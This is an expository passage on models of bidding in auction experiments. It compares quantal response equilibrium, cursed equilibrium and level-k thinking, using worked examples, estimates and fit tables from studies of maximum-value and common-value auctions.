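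The noise can also be represented as a preference. *Sampling logit equilibrium and endogenous payoff distortion* (2026) restates the result that a logit equilibrium is also an ordinary equilibrium of a game with different payoffs, in which each choice earns a bonus of −(1/λ) times the logarithm of its probability. The bonus is larger for rarer choices, so the noisy bidder acts like a bidder who makes no errors but has a taste for variety.

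### An auction in which overbidding is free

A little noise can produce a lot of overbidding in the maximum-value auction of Ivanov and colleagues. In this second-price auction, the object is worth the higher of the two bidders' signals, which range from 0 to 10, and in the symmetric equilibrium both bidders bid their signals. Camerer, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *Quantal response and nonequilibrium beliefs explain overbidding in maximum-value auctions*, call this equilibrium "just about as weak as an equilibrium can possibly be", because a bidder whose rival follows it loses nothing by bidding above their own signal.

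Suppose bids must be whole numbers from 0 to 10, and a bidder with a signal of 5 faces a rival who bids his own signal. If the bidder bids 5, he beats rivals with signals of 0 to 4 and makes a profit of 5, 4, 3, 2 or 1. Each rival signal has a probability of 1/11, so his expected profit is 15/11, or about 1.36. If he bids 10, he also beats rivals with signals of 6 to 9. But the object is then worth the rival's signal, which is also the price, so he makes no profit or loss on these extra wins.

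Bidding below the signal does cost money. With a bid of 4 he ties with a rival whose signal is 4, wins the coin toss half the time, and so gives up half of a profit of 1. Lower bids also lose auctions that would have earned him more, and a bid k below the signal costs k²/22 on average. The table applies the logit rule to these payoffs with λ = 3.59, Camerer and colleagues' estimate when a single λ is fitted to all their subjects.

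| Bid | Expected payoff, in elevenths | Probability at λ = 3.59 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.2% |
| 1 | 7 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 10.5 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 13 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 14.5 | 11.0% |
| Each bid from 5 to 10 | 15 | 13.0% |

About 65% of his bids are above his signal, 13% equal it and 22% are below it. His average bid is about 6.6. He has no false belief and no special wish to win. He overbids because five of the bids that are too high cost him nothing, while every bid that is too low costs him something.

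A more precise bidder would overbid more often here, because he makes fewer underbids, the only errors that lower his payoff. Someone choosing one of the 11 bids at random would bid above 5 about 45% of the time. A perfectly precise bidder, who spreads his choices evenly over the six best bids, would do so 83% of the time.

Overbidding is concentrated at low signals. With a signal of 0, no bid loses money, and the average bid is 5. With a signal of 10, there is no room to overbid, and the average bid is 8.9. Average bids therefore rise by only about 4 as the signal rises from 0 to 10. The bids that Camerer and colleagues collected follow roughly this pattern. Median bids stayed between about 3 and 5 for signals below 5, then rose with the signal and stayed slightly above it.

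The result also depends on which bids the analyst counts as separate options. If the bidder in the example could bid up to 20, he would have fifteen ways to overbid at no cost instead of five, and 85% of his choices would be above his signal. In the actual experiment, subjects could bid anything up to $1,000,000 in steps of a cent. Camerer and colleagues grouped the bids into 50-cent steps up to $12 and into wider steps above that. Where payoffs are flat, this grouping affects the prediction a good deal.

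Noise does not raise bids in every auction. In a first-price private-value auction with two bidders and values spread evenly between 0 and 100, the equilibrium bid is half one's value. Against a rival who bids that way, a bidder with a value of 60 expects a profit of 18 from bidding 30, and 16 from bidding either 20 or 40. Overbidding by 10 therefore lowers expected profit as much as underbidding by 10, and the logit rule makes the two errors equally likely.

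### When rivals are noisy too

The 65% is one response to a rival who always bids his signal. A rival who follows the logit rule would not do that, and in a QRE every bidder knows this. A QRE is a fixed point, meaning that when all bidders respond by the logit rule to the others' actual distribution of bids, their responses reproduce that distribution. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that at least one QRE always exists, and that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise disappears.

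To see the effect of the rival's noise, suppose he follows the logit rule from the last example at every signal. His bid is now less informative about his signal. The table shows the object's average value to our bidder with a signal of 5, given the rival's bid.

| How the rival bids | Rival bids 4 | Rival bids 5 | Rival bids 6 | Rival bids 7 | Rival bids 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always his signal | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
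| Logit, λ = 3.59 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| At random, λ = 0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

When a noisy rival bids 5, he may have bid too low on a signal of 7, so the object is worth 5.6 on average and buying it for 5 is profitable. When he bids 8, he may well have bid too high on a low signal, so anyone who outbids him pays 8 for an object worth 6.9 on average. The best whole-number bid for our bidder is now 6, a small overbid. Large overbids are no longer harmless, and a bid of 10 loses about 0.10 on average.

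The rival's noise also reduces the loss from underbidding. Because the rival often overbids, a low bid misses fewer bargains, and a bid of 0 now earns 0.58 less than the best bid, down from 1.14 less. When our bidder applies the logit rule to these new payoffs, still with λ = 3.59, about 51% of his choices are above his signal and 33% are below.

The rival would in turn adjust to this second response, so it is not the fixed point either, but it shows why overbidding limits itself. Bidding too high costs nothing only while the rival bids his signal. Once noise spreads bids upwards, further overbidding becomes expensive. Camerer and colleagues computed the fixed points for several values of λ. At the lowest, 0.114, bids hardly depend on signals. At the highest, 4.509, they stay well above low signals and follow high signals more closely.

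In the last row of the table, the extreme case, the rival bids at random. Beating him reveals nothing about the object, so there is no winner's curse, and our bidder should bid r(5), about 6.4, if he can bid fractions. A fully cursed bidder and a random L1 would bid this amount against any rival because they believe that bids and signals are unconnected, and here that belief is true.

At intermediate levels of noise, bids still depend on signals, but less closely. Winning therefore tells a bidder less, and one with correct beliefs makes a smaller value adjustment. Camerer and colleagues conclude that any QRE with some noise will look like partly cursed behaviour. An analyst who assumes that rivals bid without error could therefore estimate a positive χ even when bidders fully account for how rivals' bids depend on their signals.

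### Bidders with different precision

So far both bidders have had the same λ. In heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium (HQRE), λ can differ between bidders. *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2008) defines HQRE so that each player knows his own λ but not anyone else's. Everyone knows how λ is distributed in the population and how players with each λ behave, so beliefs about rivals are still correct on average. If everyone has the same λ, HQRE reduces to ordinary logit QRE.

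A precise bidder with a low signal has good reason to overbid when his rivals are imprecise. Some rivals with high signals will bid too low by mistake, and he can buy a valuable object cheaply if he bids enough to beat them. So precise bidders, like imprecise ones, may bid above their signals, but only as far as it is profitable.

Treating a group of bidders as one typical bidder can be misleading. In the earlier example, with a signal of 5 and a rival who bids his signal, imagine that half of the bidders choose at random and the other half are perfectly precise, spreading their choices evenly over the bids from 5 to 10. This group overbids 64% of the time, almost exactly as often as the single bidder with λ = 3.59. But the group bids 0 as often as it bids 4, about 4.5% of the time each, whereas the single bidder bids 4 fifty times as often as 0. Golman (2011), in *Quantal Response Equilibria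 with Heterogeneous Agents*, shows that this problem is general. Even if each person's random terms are independent and have the same distribution for every choice, the random terms of a representative person who reproduces the group's behaviour almost never are.

### Can QRE fit anything?

QRE has fitted the results of many experiments well. But Haile and colleagues show that without restrictions on the random terms, it can reproduce any pattern of choices in any single game, as long as every option has some chance of being chosen. This is still true if the terms for different options are required only to be independent, or only to have the same distribution.

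Goeree and colleagues give a simple way to construct such a fit. Suppose one option pays 1 and another pays 2. A random disturbance adds 2 to the first payoff with a probability of 90% and subtracts 18 with a probability of 10%, while the second payoff is left unchanged. The disturbance averages zero, but 90% of the time it makes the first option appear to pay 3, so the person picks the worse option. Other numbers would produce any other percentage.

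Haile and colleagues point out that if any payoffs are compatible with any behaviour, then nobody can infer unknown payoffs from behaviour in one game. This hardly affects laboratory work, where the experimenter sets the payoffs, but an analyst who has only a record of bids could not learn the bidders' values from it. Haile and colleagues argue that a good fit is informative only to the extent that the assumptions added to QRE could have made the fit bad, and they stress that they are not criticizing QRE itself.

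The usual reply is that nearly everyone who applies QRE does make such assumptions. The logit version has only one free parameter per person or per population, so it cannot fit every pattern of choices. Goeree and colleagues also propose a broader class, regular QRE, which does not specify a distribution. It requires that every option have some chance of being chosen, that choice probabilities change smoothly with payoffs, that an option become more likely when its own payoff rises, and that better options be more likely than worse ones. The last requirement rules out the 90% example.

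These conditions can rule out most combinations of choice frequencies. In matching pennies, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Goeree and colleagues study a version where one of the matching outcomes pays the first player 9 instead of 1. They find that regular QRE allows only a sixth of all possible combinations. In the auction, an analyst can use the observed bids to calculate what each possible bid would have earned. If subjects with a signal of 5 bid 2 more often than 4, even though 4 would have earned more, no regular QRE would fit their bids.

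The conditions may not always be reasonable. Goeree and colleagues show that people who judge some payoffs much less accurately than others can pick a bad option with a hard-to-judge payoff more often than a better one. They say they know of no systematic evidence that this happens. It seems at least possible in an auction, where the payoff from an unusually high bid may be harder to work out than the payoff from bidding one's signal.

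Analysts can also make a failing model fit by adding a preference. Haile and colleagues mention a matching-pennies experiment whose data rejected QRE with independent, identically distributed random terms until the analysts added risk aversion. They think comparisons across games are more promising than a good fit in one game. For instance, if the random terms stay the same and nothing else about the game changes, removing one option should never make another less likely. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) develops a statistical test of this broad kind that does not require choosing a distribution for the random terms. Such tests are weak if the random terms may differ from game to game, and many earlier studies estimated a new λ for each treatment.

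### Noise in beliefs instead of choices

Keeping λ fixed also creates a problem. Because λ multiplies payoffs, doubling all the stakes has the same effect as doubling λ, which would raise the share of overbids in the first worked example from 65% to 71%. Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, reports that several experiments found no such effect of scale. He also shows that the problem extends beyond logit, since any regular QRE that explains the usual departures from equilibrium must respond noticeably when all payoffs are multiplied by a constant or have a constant added to them.

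Friedman proposes a noisy belief equilibrium, in which players always choose the best option given their beliefs, but those beliefs vary randomly around what others actually do. Changing the scale of the payoffs doesn't change which option is best, so it has no effect on choices. In any single matching-pennies-type game, his model and regular QRE allow exactly the same choice frequencies, so data from one such game cannot distinguish them.

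The maximum-value auction could better distinguish quantal response from noisy beliefs. With a signal of 5, a bid of 4 can never earn more than a bid of 5, and it earns less whenever the rival might bid 4. A bidder who best responds to noisy beliefs would bid 4 only if he felt sure that the rival would not bid 4. The logit bidder, however, underbids in a fifth to a third of his choices in the two worked examples. Noisy beliefs could still produce overbids, because how far above 5 it is profitable to bid depends on how the rival bids.

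People's choices and beliefs may well both be noisy. In *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, Friedman and Ward (2019) asked subjects five times what they expected their opponents to do in the same simple game, without telling them any results in between. A typical subject's answers spanned 23 percentage points. Removing either kind of noise from the statistical model made its predictions of subjects' choices worse by about the same amount. Given their stated beliefs, subjects chose better options more often, as regular QRE requires, but those beliefs were wrong on average, whereas QRE assumes they are correct. Friedman and Ward warn that ignoring noise in beliefs can bias estimates of a model's parameters. In a logit QRE, the parameter affected would be λ.

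## Which model fits the same common-value bids best?

No single model fits best in every auction. Level-k thinking fits inexperienced bidders better than cursed equilibrium in two sets of second-price auctions, and somewhat worse in a set of first-price auctions. In the maximum-value auction, level-k beliefs combined with the random errors of quantal response fit best. The estimates also depend heavily on the model's other assumptions. For example, the same 506 bids imply a precision of 3.59 if bidders have correct beliefs and 12.93 if they are level-k thinkers.

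Most of these comparisons use the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability a model gives to the bids people made. It is usually negative, and closer to zero is better. If one model scores 10 points higher than another on 100 bids, it gives the average bid about 10% more probability. A model with more free parameters can usually score higher by fitting chance patterns in the data, so analysts subtract a penalty for each parameter. The two common penalties are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). BIC penalises extra parameters more heavily in all but tiny samples.

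### How cursed do bidders look?

Eyster and Rabin estimated χ without level-k types or errors that depend on cost. For Avery and Kagel's auctions, where the object is worth the sum of two signals, they assumed that each subject's bid is the best one given his χ and the bids that others actually made, plus a random error. For Kagel and Levin's first-price auctions, they looked for the χ whose equilibrium comes closest to the bids. They sorted those results by group size and the spread of the signals, not by experience.

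| Auctions | Best-fitting χ |
|---|---|
| Avery-Kagel second-price, inexperienced | 1.48 |
| Avery-Kagel second-price, experienced | 0.63 |
| Kagel-Levin first-price, 3 bidders | 1.63 |
| Kagel-Levin first-price, 4 bidders | 0.51 |
| Kagel-Levin first-price, 5 bidders | 0.41 |
| Kagel-Levin first-price, 6 bidders | 0.64 |
| Kagel-Levin first-price, 7 bidders | 0.54 |

χ is a weight on a belief, so a value above 1 makes no sense. Among Avery and Kagel's subjects, only 4 of the 23 beginners have an individual estimate between 0 and 1, compared with 8 of the 14 experienced bidders. Some beginners bid more than their signal plus 4, which is more than the object could be worth. Raising χ above 1 brings the model closer to such bids but doesn't explain them. The evidence against equilibrium (χ = 0) is stronger than the evidence for any particular χ, because in both groups every χ above 0 and up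 to 1 fits better than 0. Experience seems to reduce cursedness, although the experienced group is small and the people who came back for more auctions may not be typical.

If people also overbid for some other reason, this inflates the estimate of χ most in small groups. In the first-price design, the fully cursed bid exceeds the equilibrium bid by a/6 with three bidders and 5a/14 with seven. Suppose everyone bids an extra a/10 because they enjoy winning. An analyst who ignores this will overestimate χ by 0.6 with three bidders, but by only 0.28 with seven.

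Christensen (2008), in *Cursed Equilibrium Revisited*, reports an experiment that shows how much the estimate of χ can depend on group size. At the University of Bergen, 32 students bid in the Kagel-Levin first-price design with a = 50 kroner, in groups of four and of eight. The average χ was above 1 for 27 of them, and 27 had a lower χ in the larger groups. On average, the students bid 5.42 kroner below their signals. Someone who always bid that far below his signal would have a χ of 1.57 in a group of four and 1.04 in a group of eight. The actual averages in the two sessions were 1.47 and 1.60 with four bidders, and 1.06 and 1.20 with eight.

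Christensen proposes a simpler model in which people bid a weighted average of the equilibrium bid and their own signal. The weight on the signal was between 0 and 1 for 27 of the 32 students, and it varied less with group size. Part of this improvement is automatic, since the new model allows higher bids. The model may also suit these particular students. In the first series of each session, 10% to 15% of their bids were within a krone of the signal, whereas Crawford and Iriberri found that only 6 of 255 bids by Kagel and Levin's beginners equaled the signal.

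Quantal response might explain some of what looks like cursedness. Eyster and Rabin argue that it cannot explain why subjects in Avery and Kagel's auctions bid too much with low signals and too little with high ones, because random errors would fall on both sides of the best bid. But errors may not be able to fall on both sides if subjects only consider bids between 2 and 8, the lowest and highest values the object could have. A bidder with a signal of 1, whose equilibrium bid is 2, could then only bid too high, and a bidder with a signal of 4, whose equilibrium bid is 8, could only bid too low.

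### Level-k thinking against cursed equilibrium

Crawford and Iriberri compared the two theories of false beliefs on three sets of bids by inexperienced subjects, using only the first five periods. In both models, each subject belongs to one type throughout and makes logit errors, with expected payoffs calculated from the subject's own beliefs. The level-k model has a random L0, random and truthful versions of L1 and L2, and an equilibrium type. The cursed model has a random L0 and eleven cursed types, with χ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

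In the main results, each subject has his own precision, so most of the parameters are precisions. The rest are the shares of the types. Here too, a BIC closer to zero is better.

| | Kagel-Levin first-price | Kagel-Levin second-price | Avery-Kagel second-price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 51 | 28 | 23 |
| Log-likelihood, level-k | −1658.30 | −918.26 | −668.23 |
| Log-likelihood, cursed | −1635.96 | −950.91 | −677.65 |
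| Parameters, level-k | 55 | 32 | 27 |
| Parameters, cursed | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| BIC, level-k | −1724.48 | −952.60 | −696.05 |
| BIC, cursed | −1710.56 | −992.76 | −712.68 |

In the first-price auctions, the cursed model assigns the average bid about 9% more probability than level-k does. Level-k assigns it about 26% more than the cursed model in Kagel and Levin's second-price auctions and 9% more in Avery and Kagel's. Only the 26% gap is large, and it comes from the data that Crawford and Iriberri trust least.

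The cursed model fits better in the first-price auctions mainly because some subjects bid between the equilibrium bid and the fully cursed bid, where there is no level-k type. In the second-price auctions, intermediate values of χ improve the fit only slightly. Some of Kagel and Levin's subjects bid above their signals in those auctions, which is higher than any cursed type would bid but close to what a truthful L2 would bid.

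These subjects probably don't think like a truthful L2. Crawford and Iriberri suspect that the subjects underestimate the risk of winning at too high a price, as people seem to do in second-price auctions with private values. Their model has no type who makes this mistake, so truthful L2 serves as a proxy for it. Level-k's largest lead in fit is therefore weak evidence for level-k beliefs.

The type shares in Kagel and Levin's second-price auctions are also unusual. Random L1 accounts for only 21% of the subjects there, compared with 59% in the first-price auctions and 65% in Avery and Kagel's. The largest group is truthful L2, at 32%. When Crawford and Iriberri leave out the truthful types, they classify 18% of these subjects as L0, who bid entirely at random. They take this as a sign that the model is probably wrong for these auctions.

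Even in the first-price auctions, the conclusion about what most subjects believe depends on an assumption about their errors. The estimated shares are 59% random L1, 18% truthful L1, 4% random L2, and 16% either truthful L2 or equilibrium bidders. The last three groups all aim for almost the same bid, about a/2 below their signal, so the model can separate some of them only by the pattern of their errors. If the model requires all subjects of the same type to have the same precision, the share of random L1 falls to 35% and that of truthful L1 rises to 54%.

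The published BICs penalize extra parameters less than the standard formula does. Their penalty is half the number of parameters times the base-10 logarithm of the number of bids. The standard formula uses the natural logarithm, which makes the penalty 2.3 times as large. The log-likelihoods appear to be natural logarithms, judging by their size. With the standard penalty, the cursed model's lead in the first-price auctions shrinks from 14 points to 3, while level-k's leads in the other two datasets grow. Giving each type its own precision also then scores better in all three datasets than giving each subject his own, which reverses Crawford and Iriberri's conclusion that subject-specific precisions are worth the extra parameters. With type-specific precisions, the cursed and level-k models are practically tied in the first-price auctions.

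Before fitting the models, Crawford and Iriberri also moved 21 of the 510 bids in the three datasets to the nearest bid that a rational player could make under some belief about the others. They argue that forcing the error term to account for "crazy" bids would distort the estimates more than moving them does. This is reasonable if such bids are slips, but a few may reflect a misunderstanding of the auction that neither model describes. Moving these bids and capping χ at 1 helps explain why their estimates for Avery and Kagel's beginners look more sensible than Eyster and Rabin's.

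### Adding false beliefs to quantal response

Crawford and Iriberri fit QRE only to private-value auctions. Camerer and colleagues compared all three ideas on one set of bids in the maximum-value auction. Each of 46 Caltech students bid once for each of the 11 possible signals, with no feedback between bids, for a total of 506 bids.

To fit QRE, Camerer and colleagues calculated what each possible bid would have earned on average against the subjects' actual bids, then estimated the precision that best explains the subjects' choices given those payoffs. This method assumes that subjects have correct beliefs. The cursed versions mix these payoffs with the ones expected by someone who ignores the link between bids and signals. In the level-k versions, an L1 bidder believes the opponent is an L0 who bids at random, an L2 believes the opponent is an L1 who makes logit errors, and an L3 believes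 the opponent is an L2 who also makes logit errors. A single parameter determines the shares of the four levels.

Each belief model comes in two versions, one with the same precision for everyone and one with a separate precision for each subject. The table gives the median precision where it varies. In the last column, 0 means the model predicts bids no better than random bidding does, and 1 means it predicts them as well as the actual frequencies of each bid at each signal would. Lower AIC and BIC values in the table are better.

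| Model | Precision (λ) | Beliefs | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC | Relative fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRE | 3.59 | Correct | 1 | −1447.8 | 2897.6 | 2899.4 | 0.40 |
| QRE, varying λ | 5.12 | Correct | 46 | −1317.6 | 2727.2 | 2811.3 | 0.54 |
| Cursed QRE | 3.66 | χ = 0.1 | 2 | −1440.4 | 2884.8 | 2888.5 | 0.41 |
| Cursed QRE, varying λ | 6.55 | χ = 0.2 | 47 | −1289.7 | 2673.4 | 2759.3 | 0.58 |
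| Level-k QRE | 12.93 | L0–L3: 9%, 25%, 34%, 31% | 2 | −1346.3 | 2696.6 | 2700.3 | 0.51 |
| Level-k QRE, varying λ | 11.06 | L0–L3: 4%, 17%, 34%, 45% | 47 | −1280.9 | 2655.8 | 2741.7 | 0.59 |

Adding level-k beliefs raises the estimated precision from 3.59 to 12.93. If one bid would earn 0.1 less than another, a subject is 70% as likely to choose the worse bid as the better one at the lower precision, but only 27% as likely at the higher precision. An analyst who assumes correct beliefs has to treat many bids as careless, whereas one who allows level-k beliefs can treat some of them as sensible responses to a mistaken view of the rival and assign some of the most erratic bidding to L0.

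Level-k beliefs are consistent with an especially wide range of bids in this auction. An L1 never aims to bid less than 5, even with a signal of 0. If an L2 with a signal of 3 expects his rival to follow that rule exactly, he thinks every bid below 5 will lose. He is therefore indifferent between bidding 0, 3 or 4.99, and almost any low bid fits his beliefs. The L1s in the fitted model make errors, so the L2 is not completely indifferent, but he still expects small losses from many different bids.

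Cursedness adds little once the model includes random errors. The estimated χ is only 0.1 when all bidders share the same precision and 0.2 when each has their own. Overbidding costs bidders little in this auction, so random errors already account for much of it. The estimates of χ may not hold in auctions where overbidding costs more.

The type shares also differ from Crawford and Iriberri's. Random L1 was the most common type in two of their three datasets, but in the maximum-value auction L2 and L3 together make up at least 65% of the subjects. Some of this difference comes from the model's distribution of levels, whose single parameter cannot make L1 more than about 38% of the population. Comparing the two sets of shares therefore does not establish whether people reason at the same level in different auctions.

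### What counts as a better fit?

If one model is a special case of another, the more general model can never have a lower maximum likelihood. QRE is cursed QRE with χ = 0, so analysts can test whether adding χ improves the fit by more than chance would. Camerer and colleagues find that it does, whether or not the model gives each subject a separate precision. They also find strong evidence that precision varies between subjects.

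Level-k QRE does not contain QRE as a special case, because no mix of its levels gives everyone correct beliefs. To compare such pairs of models, Camerer and colleagues use Vuong's test, which measures one model's likelihood advantage against how much that advantage varies across the data. When each bidder has a separate precision parameter, level-k beliefs fit significantly better than correct beliefs, but not significantly better than cursed beliefs.

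Level-k QRE with individual precisions has the best AIC, but the version with a common precision, which has only two parameters instead of 47, has the best BIC. Camerer and colleagues based the BIC penalty on the number of subjects. If they had used the number of bids, the two-parameter version would lead by about 149 points instead of 41, and individual precisions would no longer improve the BIC of the model with correct beliefs. Neither count is obviously right, since one person's 11 bids are not independent but do contain more information than a single bid.

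Individual bidders are much harder to classify than the group. Camerer and colleagues assigned a subject to a model only if it fitted his bids significantly better than both of the others, allowing precision to vary by subject in all three. This put 8 subjects in the cursed group, 5 in the group with correct beliefs and only 2 in the level-k group, even though level-k has the highest likelihood overall. The other 31 of the 46 could not be assigned, and at a stricter level of significance that number rises to 38. For most subjects, 11 bids in this auction do not show whether the person holds a false belief or which one.

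All of these models rely on logit errors. Without errors, every version gives zero probability to bids that subjects made, so Camerer and colleagues reject all the error-free versions. They can therefore compare different beliefs only in combination with the same theory of mistakes. If people's errors follow another pattern, the estimates of χ and of the level-k shares may partly reflect that mismatch. Camerer and colleagues say that the maximum-value auction is not very useful for comparing theories of belief assuming perfect best responses, but is useful for showing that people do not respond perfectly.

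### The same auction with different subjects

Camerer and colleagues also fitted their models to bids that Ivanov and colleagues had collected earlier. The 108 subjects made 1,188 bids with the same rules, instructions and software, before Ivanov and colleagues introduced the treatment changes they were testing. These bids were far more extreme. About 27% of subjects bid 100 or more at least once, though the object could not be worth more than 10, and 2.3% of all bids were exactly 1,000,000.

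If all bidders must have the same precision, the best estimate for these bids is exactly 0, so QRE predicts random bidding. If each bidder can have a different precision, QRE fits about as well as it does in the newer data, and level-k beliefs again give the best fit.

| Individual precisions in every model | Ivanov and colleagues' subjects | Caltech subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Median λ, correct beliefs | 1.30 | 5.12 |
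| χ, cursed beliefs | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Median λ, level-k beliefs | 1.88 | 11.06 |
| Relative fit, correct beliefs | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Relative fit, cursed beliefs | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Relative fit, level-k beliefs | 0.61 | 0.59 |

The models rank the same in both groups, but their estimated parameters differ. An analyst who corrected the other group's bids using χ = 0.2 from the Caltech students would be assuming less than half the cursedness estimated for that group. The difference matters because in most real auctions, an analyst inferring values from bids would have to take χ or λ from another group.

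The models' ranking can also depend on how an experimenter collects choices. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games (2025)* compares models of a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or end it as the stakes grow. It uses a cognitive hierarchy, a model related to level-k in which players respond to a mixture of lower types. A hybrid of this hierarchy and quantal response has the highest likelihood in every treatment, but its lead over quantal response alone is no longer significant when subjects must give a complete plan in advance. Subjects in the maximum-value auction also gave a bid for every signal before learning any results. Evidence from a different game cannot settle the auction comparison, but it is a reason to check that comparison with another way of collecting bids.

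### Are bidders partly cursed, or are some fully cursed?

An average χ cannot show whether each bidder is partly cursed or some are fully cursed and others are not cursed at all. *Bidding in first-price and second-price interdependent-values auctions* (Turocy and Cason, 2015) estimated χ separately for each bidder in an experiment with 192 students at the University of East Anglia. Each student bid in 40 two-person auctions, whereas Crawford and Iriberri used five bids per person and Camerer and colleagues used 11.

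A bidder with signal x, facing a rival with signal y, valued the object at (1 − γ)x + γy. With γ = 0 the auction had private values, with γ = 1/2 the object was worth the same to both bidders, and γ = 1/4 was in between. The equilibrium bid is the same for every γ, so equilibrium bidding can't explain any change in bids across these auctions. Cursed bids change with γ because the rival's signal matters more when γ is higher.

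Turocy and Cason report that more than half the participants had an estimated χ of 0 or 1, the two most common values. In the common-value auctions, the average χ was 0.53 under the first-price rule and 0.48 under the second-price rule, but these averages describe few of the participants. Crawford and Iriberri also found clusters at the two extremes, although intermediate values noticeably improved the fit in their first-price data. On the whole, these results support interpreting the average χ as a mix of different types of bidders more than as a measure of partial understanding, though some bidders do seem to be in between.

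Cursedness alone could not explain the first-price bids. Sellers earned an average of £4.29 in the common-value auctions, slightly more than the £4.20 that fully cursed bidders would have paid and well above the equilibrium figure of £3.40. They earned even more, £4.92, when γ was 1/4, although cursed equilibrium predicts that revenue rises with γ.

Turocy and Cason therefore added a second parameter, α, for how heavily a bidder weighs the money he gives up by bidding more than he needed to win. A risk-neutral profit maximiser has an α of 1. The average α was 0.61 in the common-value auctions, 0.54 in the private-value auctions and 0.35 in the intermediate auctions. This accounts for the high revenue in the intermediate auctions, but only by assuming that people underweight the cost of higher bids most in those auctions. Turocy and Cason call it a partial account and suggest that the intermediate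 valuation rule may be harder to think about.

### What happens as bidders gain experience?

Over the 40 auctions, the first-price bidders learned to take the cost of high bids more seriously, but they did not become less cursed. In the common-value auctions, average α rose from 0.46 in the first half to 0.73 in the second, while average χ barely changed, from 0.50 to 0.51. Turocy and Cason conclude that cursed bidders rarely have a moment of insight. In their second-price estimates, however, average χ fell from 0.60 to 0.40 with common values and from 0.43 to 0.32 in the intermediate case.

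Experience also affects whether the comparisons are fair. Level-k is a theory of beginners, so the first five periods suit it better than they suit cursed equilibrium or QRE. In the maximum-value experiment, subjects received no feedback. These results may therefore apply more to beginners than to people who bid for a living, though practice in a trade does not always carry over to experiments. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) cites an experiment by Dyer and colleagues in which managers of construction firms with real bidding experience did no better than students.

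Cursed equilibrium assumes that players predict one another's bids correctly, but Cohen and Li argue that people with enough experience to do so should also have noticed their own costly mistakes. They therefore drop that assumption and keep only players' neglect of the link between what others do and what those others know. In their model, a player may hold any belief about the others that is consistent with the others also being cursed. When they also require that players rule out no possible action at the start, Cohen and Li find that the model fits the direction of the errors in Avery and Kagel's auctions. Cursed equilibrium could therefore fit poorly because people mispredict one another's bids, even if they still neglect what those bids reveal.

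The same analysis shows why level-k is hard to outperform on fit when the analyst can choose L0 freely. An L1 player who expects L0 players to ignore their own information already reasons like a cursed player. Cohen and Li show that a population of L1 players can reproduce any behaviour their theory allows, provided that the analyst may pick a different L0 for each player and each signal. Comparing the theories is therefore informative only if the analyst fixes L0 in advance.

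At higher levels, the two theories can make different predictions even without that restriction. In an example from Cohen and Li, the state is good with probability 3/4 and bad otherwise. An informed player takes part only in the good state. An uninformed player gets 0 if he stays out. If he enters, he gets 1 when the informed player takes part. When she does not, he gets −1 in the good state and −5 in the bad one.

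Someone who reasons correctly knows that the informed player is absent only in the bad state, so he expects −0.5 from entering and stays out. A cursed player also expects her to be absent a quarter of the time, but does not connect this with the state. He thinks her absence would lower his payoff by 2 on average, so he expects 0.25 from entering and enters. An L1 who expects her to choose at random expects −0.5 from entering and stays out. An L2 stays out whatever L0 the analyst chooses, because he correctly works out when she takes part. In an experiment on this game, frequent entry would favour cursedness over the usual version of level-k, although players who make random errors would also enter some of the time.

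## Does overbidding persist when little is left to guess about rivals?

Overbidding often persists when bidders know exactly how their rival will bid, and people make a similar mistake in tasks that have no rival. False beliefs about rivals therefore cannot fully explain the winner's curse. Many people also struggle with conditional reasoning, which here means working out in advance what they could infer from an event such as winning. However, random error can hide the effect of correcting a belief.

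In cursed equilibrium and level-k thinking, a bidder is wrong about how his rivals bid but responds sensibly to what he believes. An experimenter can test both models by telling him how his rivals bid, which should make him overbid less.

### Bidding against one's own earlier bids

Ivanov and colleagues ran this test with 134 students at Ohio State University, using the maximum-value auction, in which bidding one's signal is the equilibrium. In part I, each student bid once with each of the 11 signals against other students, and learned nothing about the results. In part II, each student bid 11 more times against a computer. The students knew that the computer would draw a signal and repeat the bid they themselves had made with that signal in part I.

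The experiment had three treatments. The 62 students in the Baseline treatment had to remember the bids they had made a few minutes before. The 46 in the ShowBidFn treatment saw their earlier bids on the screen. The 26 in the MinBid treatment could not bid below their signals in either part, and knew that the others could not either.

Overbidding in this auction is profitable only if rivals sometimes bid less than their signals. A student who never bid below his signal in part I knows that his part II rival never does so either, so he can gain nothing by overbidding and may lose. Ivanov and colleagues therefore argued that if beliefs cause the curse, overbidding should fall between part I and part II and should be lower in the MinBid treatment from the start.

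A student counted as an Overbidder if at least 6 of his 11 bids were more than 0.25 above his signal but no higher than 10, the most the object could be worth.

| | Baseline | ShowBidFn | MinBid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 62 | 46 | 26 |
| Overbidders in part I | 25 | 18 | 19 |
| Of these, still Overbidders in part II | 14 | 10 | 14 |
| Of these, mostly bid their signal or less in part II | 6 | 4 | 3 |
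| Of these, mostly bid above 10 in part II | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Of these, no clear pattern in part II | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| All Overbidders in part II, including new ones | 23 | 16 | 15 |

Only 13 of the 62 original Overbidders switched to bidding mostly their signal or less. Those who remained Overbidders showed no decline in their median bids. Only 15% to 23% of their part II bids, depending on the treatment, were best responses to their own earlier bids. In the Baseline treatment, they gave up an average of 5.62 experimental currency units in expected profit over part II, or about $2.80.

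The MinBid comparison also went against the prediction. In part I, 60.5% of bids in that treatment were overbids, compared with 42.8% in the other two. Ivanov and colleagues attribute the higher figure to the ban on low bids, which left bidders fewer alternatives to overbidding. The average size of the overbids was almost the same with and without the ban.

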